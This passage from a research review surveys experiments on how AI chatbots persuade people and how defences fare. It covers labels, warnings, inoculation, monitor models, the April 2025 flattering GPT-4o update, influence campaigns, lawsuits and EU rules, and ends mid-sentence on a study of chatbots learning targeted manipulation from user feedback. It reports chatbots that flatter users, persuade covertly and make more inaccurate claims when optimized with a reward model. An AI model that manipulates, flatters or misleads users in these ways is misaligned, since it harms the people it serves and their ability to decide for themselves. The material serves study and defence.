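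Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest set of these trials. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted about it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The 76,977 responses covered 707 issues. In the average condition, participants ended up about 9 points closer to the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

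GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a static 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the set-up.

People's opinions of well-known candidates are harder to shift than their opinions of policies. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shift was at least ten points. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points, and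 roughly one in ten respondents there changed their voting intention, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). According to Nature Asia, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing this doesn't fully protect people by itself.

Earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders had conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed much of the variation to differences in context. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the humans a better chance. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's views, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

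| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Without limits, it sent replies of about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When it was limited to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting length and speed could be a partial defence that doesn't depend on people noticing anything, although even with both limits, the AI moved them by almost 10 points.

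Both effects had mostly faded five to ten months later. The AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A warning that makes people doubt an argument might do little to protect someone who already agrees with it and only needs prompting to act.

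### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

In the trials against debaters, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied. If people are vigilant, false claims should persuade them less than true ones, so these results are a serious problem for the idea that vigilance protects people against AI, at least on policy questions where few of them know the facts.

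People's vigilance seems to work somewhat better in a quiz with checkable answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers to ten two-option questions. Either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Accuracy was 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when arguing for the wrong one.

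Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong and made wrong about 22% of those that would have been right. People were harder to mislead than to correct, though this may only be because they were sure of some of the answers.

Participants also became warier as the quiz went on, following Claude's wrong advice about 1.6 percentage points less often with each question. They followed its right advice slightly less often too, but that decline could have been chance. Human persuaders lost no influence. This is the best sign in these trials that people can learn to resist an AI selectively. But the decline for wrong advice was only about 14 points over the whole quiz, and nobody retrained Claude between questions to regain its influence.

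### What optimization adds

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials also varied the chatbot, so they can separate the effects of optimizing it for persuasion from those of talking to any competent model. The most direct optimization used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

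The table lists the gains from this and other changes. The baselines come mostly from a later manuscript, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

| Change | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, added to open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 8.3 | 2.3 |
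| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, instead of an older one | 8.6 | 3.5 |

Personalization, which many people fear most, added the least persuasiveness. Training models to copy about 9,000 successful conversations also added almost nothing. The largest gain came from a developer's update to GPT-4o, and outsiders don't know what it changed. A developer could therefore make a chatbot more persuasive without meaning to.

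The reward model helped most with models that were less persuasive to begin with. It raised the effect of one small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older and much larger GPT-4o. People with little computing power could do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues think a reward model could do better, because theirs chose only among replies written under the same prompt.

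The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at first. A model simply told to be persuasive achieved about half of the 15.9, so optimization roughly doubled the effect. That is a large increase, but it is far from making people helpless. The test was also limited, because the researchers trained their reward model on past conversations and didn't let it keep learning from the people being persuaded.

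Accuracy generally fell as persuasion rose. Prompting the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations made 22.1 claims per conversation, with six or seven inaccurate (29.7%), compared with an average of 5.6 claims, with about one inaccurate (16.0%).

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to make many claims may run out of true ones. If so, checking a chatbot's facts would make it more accurate but not much less persuasive, unless the checks also reduced the number of claims it made.

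### Labels and warnings

The simplest defence is to label messages as AI-generated. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the shift did not differ significantly between messages labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled.

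Labelling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive in live conversation either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot moved them by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label added almost nothing to what participants knew, since at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI.

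A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This cut the shift to 6.3 points but didn't eliminate it. People in this group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, although they didn't leave it sooner.

A general warning may work about as well as a specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. A platform can show a general warning even when a covert campaign would never disclose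 its instructions.

The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI overall, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the protection was specific. But this result is only weak evidence that people became better at judging what the chatbot told them. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, and the issues had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments couldn't show whether warned people would also reject good advice.

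*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It was instructed to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased, which suggests that distrust can make a chatbot less effective even when it is trying to correct mistakes.

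### Inoculation, and whether it teaches judgement or distrust

Inoculation gives people more practice than a warning does, by showing them a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explaining how it works before they meet the real thing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. It also cites a 2010 meta-analysis which found that the protection extends to arguments the treatment didn't cover. This would be valuable against AI, since nobody can list in advance every argument a chatbot might produce.

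In the largest field test, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos on manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas. They reported in 2022 that viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques.

The protection from inoculation fades with time. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 people, in which inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, but inoculation through a game seemed to wear off sooner. Boosters that strengthened people's memory of the lesson prolonged the effect, so forgetting seems to be an important reason for the decay. A single lesson at school therefore probably wouldn't protect people far into adulthood.

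Researchers disagree about what inoculation teaches. Suppose someone believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before training, and 60% and 30% afterwards. This person falls for fewer false headlines but is also more suspicious of true ones. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games had mostly produced this kind of general suspicion.

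A later meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people came to the opposite conclusion. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), it showed that inoculation helps people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. But *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got better at telling true from false only if the lesson came with a reminder to think about accuracy. The average effect on judgement may well be real, but it seems to depend on what the lesson covers. Recognising a manipulation technique also doesn't reliably show that a claim is false, since honest people use emotional language too.

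Most of this evidence comes from headlines, posts and videos. A chatbot can mix useful answers with manipulative ones and reply to objections, so inoculation may work less well against it.

### What rejecting good advice costs

A defence can fail by letting manipulation through or by making people reject true claims. Similarly, birds that remove foreign eggs sometimes throw out their own by mistake.

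The quiz results show how the two errors trade off. Good advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1. If a share p of the advice is deceptive, listening helps on average when

(1 − p) × 12.2 > p × 15.1,

which is true as long as p is below about 45%. The table compares no defence with two imaginary ones. General distrust halves the effect of all advice, while better judgement halves the effect of deceptive advice only. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with taking the quiz alone.

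| Share of advice that is deceptive | No defence | General distrust | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +9.5 | +4.7 | +10.2 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| 80% | −9.6 | −4.8 | −3.6 |

When only a tenth of the advice is deceptive, people who are generally distrustful lose about half of what they would gain from listening. Better judgement adds less than a point, because there is little deception to stop. When most of the advice is deceptive, general distrust works nearly as well as better judgement.

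So a blunt warning makes sense on a channel that mostly carries manipulation, such as messages from unknown accounts during an election. The same warning on every chatbot conversation could do more harm than good if most of the answers are honest. But the calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. If a single deceptive answer could cost someone their savings, it might be worth rejecting a lot of good advice to avoid it.

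### Help from a second AI

A second AI could watch the conversation and warn the user only when something looks wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot sometimes flattered them, promoted brands or used other manipulative tactics. A separate model checked each reply, and an animated dog gave the warnings.

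Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the rate without help. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand, which resembles inoculation, also had no significant effect. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the written response or the briefing.

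The warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who got the effective warnings reported no greater awareness than the others. People flagged flattery least often, in 4% of cases, and complied with it most. A defence can therefore work even if users can't explain what it protected them from, and tests of recognition, which much inoculation research relies on, may be a poor guide to how people will behave.

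A monitoring system also makes both kinds of error. The main result covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether people also rejected more good ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate information. But developers can update a monitor much faster than people can learn a new habit, so defenders can respond sooner.

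### What one conversation can't show

In nearly all of these trials, paid participants had a short session with an unfamiliar chatbot. In ordinary life, people choose what to talk about, return to the same system for months and can leave if it annoys them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to reproduce these conditions. They built a chatbot service, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it.

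In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

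The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the topic mentioned. Among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention persuades much less than a whole conversation. This result supports Mercier's claim that mass persuasion mostly fails. It gives less support to his explanation, that people are vigilant, because much of the persuasion failed before anyone had to be.

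Some users did notice, though. They rated the covert chatbot slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade people in a larger share of conversations but lose more users.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between covert and open persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many users had last seen a covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among people with whom the chatbot had an opportunity to argue covertly in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. The researchers also told the chatbot to be subtle and didn't train it to persuade. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content.

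One-off trials also show little about how long defences last. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to a disclosure and stop reacting to it, as they do with repeated security warnings. A warning that halves persuasion on the first day might have almost no effect by the hundredth, and none of these trials ran long enough to test this.

They also didn't test a system that keeps learning from its users. Velez and colleagues' chatbot kept the same aim for eight weeks and never learned which arguments worked on whom. It had only about 3,100 conversations that mentioned basic income, far fewer than the 56,283 that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. A service with 100 million users could match that within hours, even if each user had only one conversation a week and the topic came up no more often than in the trial. It wouldn't have ratings of people's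 attitudes before and after each chat, so it would have to learn from other signals, such as clicks, purchases or return visits.

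## The record of institutions defending against manipulation

None of these trials lasted long enough for persuaders and defenders to adapt to each other. Email spam provides the longest record of institutions defending people against an influence that changes in response to the defence. For more than 20 years, spammers have kept whatever wording gets past the filters and sells, and mail providers have changed the filters in response.

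### Filters that learn and spammers who adapt

The first spam filters blocked known addresses and suspicious phrases. According to the news site 150sec, the most ambitious early filter scored each message against hundreds of hand-written rules, and spammers got around such rules within days by misspelling words and switching addresses. In August 2002, the programmer Paul Graham proposed training a statistical filter on each user's own mail. The filter would count how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, so developers would no longer have to guess which words marked spam.

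By 2004, spammers had adapted to these filters too. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how they padded messages with innocent words and broke up suspicious words with punctuation, then found new tricks once developers had dealt with those. The paper modelled this contest as a game, which became the basic model of adversarial classification, the task of sorting things into classes while somebody disguises them.

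The filter in the model gives each word a score,

score = log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail)],

which is positive for words that are commoner in spam. It adds up the scores, allows for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a message is 5 points over the threshold and the most innocent words score −2 each. The spammer can get it through by adding three of them. Each change costs the spammer something, so disguising a message pays only when

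cost of the cheapest disguise < gain from getting through.

Dalvi and colleagues then designed a filter that accounts for this. For each message that looks legitimate, the filter calculates the probability that a spammer produced it by disguising a message the old filter would have blocked. A message just under the threshold that contains three of the most innocent words therefore becomes suspicious.

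They tested both filters on mail from a linguists' mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could make about 20 changes to each message.

| Spammer's tactic | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that allows for the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

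The ordinary filter caught four-fifths of undisguised spam but none once the spammer added words. The improved filter restored the original performance and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary one had blocked two legitimate messages. Using synonyms gave the spammer less freedom than adding words but was harder for the improved filter to handle.

These results assume that each side knows everything about the other, including how much the spammer loses by making each change. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a filter perfectly, and studied how an attacker could work out its rules. Chastain and colleagues used their model of defensive complexity to study much the same question about parasites and their hosts' signals.

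The main version of the game also lets each side adapt only once, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) points out. When Dalvi and colleagues ran a simplified version for many rounds, it never settled. Spammers filled their messages with words typical of legitimate email, which made those words look suspicious. When spammers stopped using them, the words became signs of legitimate email again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much as hosts and parasites keep cycling in the matching game. The improved filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round.

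Keeping a spam filter up to date takes work because someone has to label new spam before the filter can learn from it. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* describes a set of filters that can detect when their accuracy may be falling and retrain without human help. On real data from blogs, this meant retraining far less often. Such automation shortens the defender's response time, though Dalvi and colleagues expected people would always have to step in regularly.

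### Raising the sender's cost and checking identity

A defence can also target the spammer's profits. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for every message. Suppose that one spam message in ten million leads to a sale worth $50, so that each message earns 0.0005 cents on average. If solving the puzzle cost a hundredth of a cent, spammers would lose heavily, while someone who sends 30 emails a day would hardly notice the cost. The idea never caught on for email, partly because spammers often send from hijacked computers, whose owners would pay for the computation.

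Identity checks have spread much further. They let a mail provider confirm that a message comes from the domain it names, and since February 2024 Google and Yahoo have required them from bulk senders. A spammer can pass the check by registering a new domain, but that domain soon gets a bad reputation and the spammer has to replace it. This defence doesn't depend on how a message is worded, which matters now that AI can produce endless new wording.

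Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam and other dangerous mail, though outsiders can't easily check this figure. By industry estimates, spam still makes up nearly half of all email. Filtering has made spam bearable but hasn't got rid of the spammers, so providers have to maintain it indefinitely. How much spam gets through also depends on how strongly providers want to avoid blocking legitimate mail. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 times to 1,000 times the penalty for missing spam, the ordinary filter let through 165 undisguised spam messages instead of 94.

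Mail providers can use a few complaints to protect everyone else, because a spammer sends nearly the same message to thousands of people. Defenders against persuasive chatbots lack this advantage, because a chatbot's conversations are private and all different.

### Five days of a flattering chatbot

A company's own product can also become a source of unwanted influence. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

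OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix therefore came about three days after the release began, and the complete fix after about five.

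OpenAI trains its models by rating their replies and making the highly rated kinds more likely. The update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new rating and other changes together weakened the main rating, which had kept flattery in check. The model became more flattering without anyone at the company wanting it to, just as a worm's manipulation of its host can evolve without a plan.

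Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so the company decided to trust the users. It had no specific test for flattery, although Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models has an entire section against flattery.

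The trial users' approval was a poor guide because the model was flattering them. Participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment also flagged flattery less than any other tactic and complied with it most.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, to treat personality problems as a reason to block one, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These are sensible changes, but nobody can say how much they have helped, because no comparable company had the same failure and changed nothing. The quick withdrawal may also be a poor guide to other cases, because OpenAI controlled the model, had kept the old version and was dealing with a sudden change. If the model had become slightly more flattering with every update, people might have taken far longer to object.

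### Campaigns that OpenAI had to find

Covert campaigns take longer to stop because their operators hide. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at news sites around the world. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI rated their impact at 5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Few earlier campaigns had scored above 2.

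The Russian operators ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also spread a video, in circulation by March 2026, that falsely accused Ecuador's government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording about plans to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. Journalists and officials answered the video and the recording long before OpenAI exposed the people behind them.

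The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Both the Iranian and Russian groups got around OpenAI's location checks, the Russians by using software that hid which country they were in.

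AI contributed differently to the two campaigns. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to produce fakes. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. He thought AI had been more valuable to the Iranians because it made their articles read well enough for real outlets to publish. One of those outlets later took down the false authors' pages, but posts by another invented journalist stayed up on a site whose staff don't review such posts before they appear.

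It's too early to know what these operators will do next, but an older case gives some idea. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called Stop News, which had posted unusually many AI-generated images. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that when the operation returned, its operators made few images, wrote more text, and used ChatGPT to script videos that they produced with other companies' AI tools. The French agency VIGINUM also noticed that the number of images fell sharply after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. The ban made the operators change their methods and suppliers, but they continued the operation.

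Their new methods didn't attract much of an audience. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos did better, with about 255,000 views on YouTube, but OpenAI found no sign that people shared them. Many other campaigns fare no better. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts promoting a fake Russian think tank, which had copied 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise describes operations that mass-produce crude content and get almost no response.

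This record probably makes covert campaigns look clumsier than they are, because it contains only the ones somebody caught. Careless operators are easier to catch, and an operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves no conversations for OpenAI to read. OpenAI can also misjudge the impact of the campaigns it finds. It first gave Stop News a rating of 3, partly because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. It lowered the rating to 2 after VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the operators had probably added their content through security flaws without the sites' knowledge. An investigator who believed the Russians' reports to their superiors would also overrate the campaign, because those reports took credit for some events the Russians hadn't caused.

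### States in court

Courts can make a company pay for harm and order it to change its product. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it. The state also objects to ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI switched on by default. It argues that the chatbot draws users in further by referring back to what they have confided.

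Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. The agreeableness they describe resembles the fault in the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but the suits cover much more than that update.

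OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company had introduced a version for teenagers in August, after Florida sued but two months before these suits. OpenAI also said that rules should apply to the whole industry. In Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

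An average like that is little evidence about the users the states are worried about. If 99% of teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

The states' evidence has the opposite weakness, because lawyers choose the worst cases. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit cites parents who blame the chatbot for a child's death. Transcripts can show that a chatbot gave dangerous replies, but not how often it changes the outcome. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 500 million would have about 45,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. To find out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

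The states may be able to win without such a comparison. They are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, so much depends on whether OpenAI misled its customers about safety. A victory would be good evidence that the company deceived its customers, but weaker evidence of how strongly its chatbot influences people.

A legal remedy could take years, judging by the cases against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took Meta to court over harm to children. Levy reports that the company agreed to stronger safety measures and an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, after a trial had begun. A chatbot developer could release many new models in that time. But a company may change its product while a lawsuit is pending, to limit what it might have to pay. OpenAI's version for teenagers might be an example, or the company might have planned it anyway.

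### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI outright. Under Article 5 of its AI Act, an authority has to establish four things:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
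- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. An effect on behaviour is enough for the second point, so an authority doesn't have to prove that a developer wanted to distort anyone's decisions. But the word "purposefully" in the first point could make it hard to apply the ban to a model that became manipulative by accident, the way GPT-4o became flattering.

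The third point requires knowing what people would have done without the AI. A controlled experiment can show this for a group of people, and the ban covers effects on groups. In the trials where chatbots persuaded people to sign petitions, for example, the researchers could estimate how many extra people signed, though signing a petition is not a significant harm. When someone comes to serious harm after months of conversations with an AI at home, there is usually no control group, and the company holds most of the records.

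The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first draft banned only subliminal techniques, and legislators added manipulative and deceptive ones during the negotiations. The ban took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but many countries were late to name those authorities. There seems to be no public record of a fine for manipulation so far.

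The EU amended the Act in 2026. As the *National Law Review* reported that July, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It didn't delay the ban on manipulation, which already applied. It also bans apps that make fake nude images from 2 December 2026.

Narrower rules can take effect sooner. California's law on companion chatbots was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about eleven months later, in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a reminder appears than whether a chatbot has impaired someone's judgement. But a developer can comply with such a rule without changing the rest of the chatbot's behaviour.

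### How long the responses took

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Release begins, 24 April 2025 | Old version restored, about 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Fake video in circulation, by March 2026 | OpenAI announces ban, October 2026 | At least 6 months |
| California's chatbot law | Bill introduced, January 2025 | Law applies, January 2026 | 11 months |
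| Iranian articles | Earliest article found, July 2025 | OpenAI announces ban, October 2026 | At least 14 months |
| States against Meta | Suits filed, 2023 | Settlement, August 2026 | About 3 years |
| EU ban on manipulation | Proposal, April 2021 | Ban applies, February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |

Only the GPT-4o case has both a precise beginning and a precise end. OpenAI may have banned the Russian and Iranian accounts some time before it announced the bans, and the campaigns may have begun before the earliest items anyone found. For the laws and lawsuits, the times in the table start at the first formal step, so they leave out the time people spent noticing a problem and deciding to act. The table also omits undiscovered campaigns, and including them would make the typical response time longer.

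A quick response may also be ineffective. Companies could measure the effect of some defences by first giving them to a random sample of users. OpenAI already tests new models this way, including the flattering version of GPT-4o, but those tests mostly measured whether users liked the model. A better test would also check, some weeks later, whether users had made worse decisions.

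## Arguments about whether defenders can keep pace with AI

Most of the institutional responses timed above took months or years, while a developer can change a chatbot overnight. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Few people deny the difference in speed, but people disagree about whether it decides who wins.

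### Why the faster side might win

In the matching game between hosts and parasites, a side that produces successful variants twenty times as often as the other is ahead about 95% of the time. AI developers may have an even larger advantage, because they can retrain a model in days or weeks.

A chatbot also has more chances to learn than many parasites do, because it gets a reaction to every message, while those parasites undergo selection only once per host. Suppose 10% of people accept some offer, and a company wants to know whether new wording would raise this to 11%. Detecting this increase with a standard statistical test takes about 15,000 people for each wording. A service with 100 million conversations a day could run more than 3,000 such comparisons daily.

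Searching on this scale could defeat defensive complexity, which protects hosts poorly against very large parasite populations. Chastain and colleagues also assumed an adversary that starts with no information about what the host's signals do. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including advertisements and sermons, so it starts with much of that information. But Chastain and colleagues also assumed that the host's responses stay fixed while the adversary learns, and people can change theirs within an hour. The theory therefore applies to AI only by analogy, and it's unclear whether people are better or worse off than the host in the model.

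Pessimists argue that manipulation can spread even if nobody intends it. If a developer trains a chatbot to earn approval, manipulation will spread wherever it earns more approval than honesty does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to culture as a whole. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, which limited how much they could harm those people. As AI systems produce and pass on more of a culture, it could change faster and depend less on people doing well. Societies would then have less time to develop "cultural antibodies", the norms and habits that protect them from harmful ideas.

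This argument is about incentives and includes no measurements of how fast any of it is happening. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. If people noticed they were losing power, they might interrupt that progress.

### Training that finds the vulnerable users

The early experimental evidence for manipulation that nobody intended comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, the chatbot learned to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. The main experiments started from a small model that its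 developer had already trained to behave safely.

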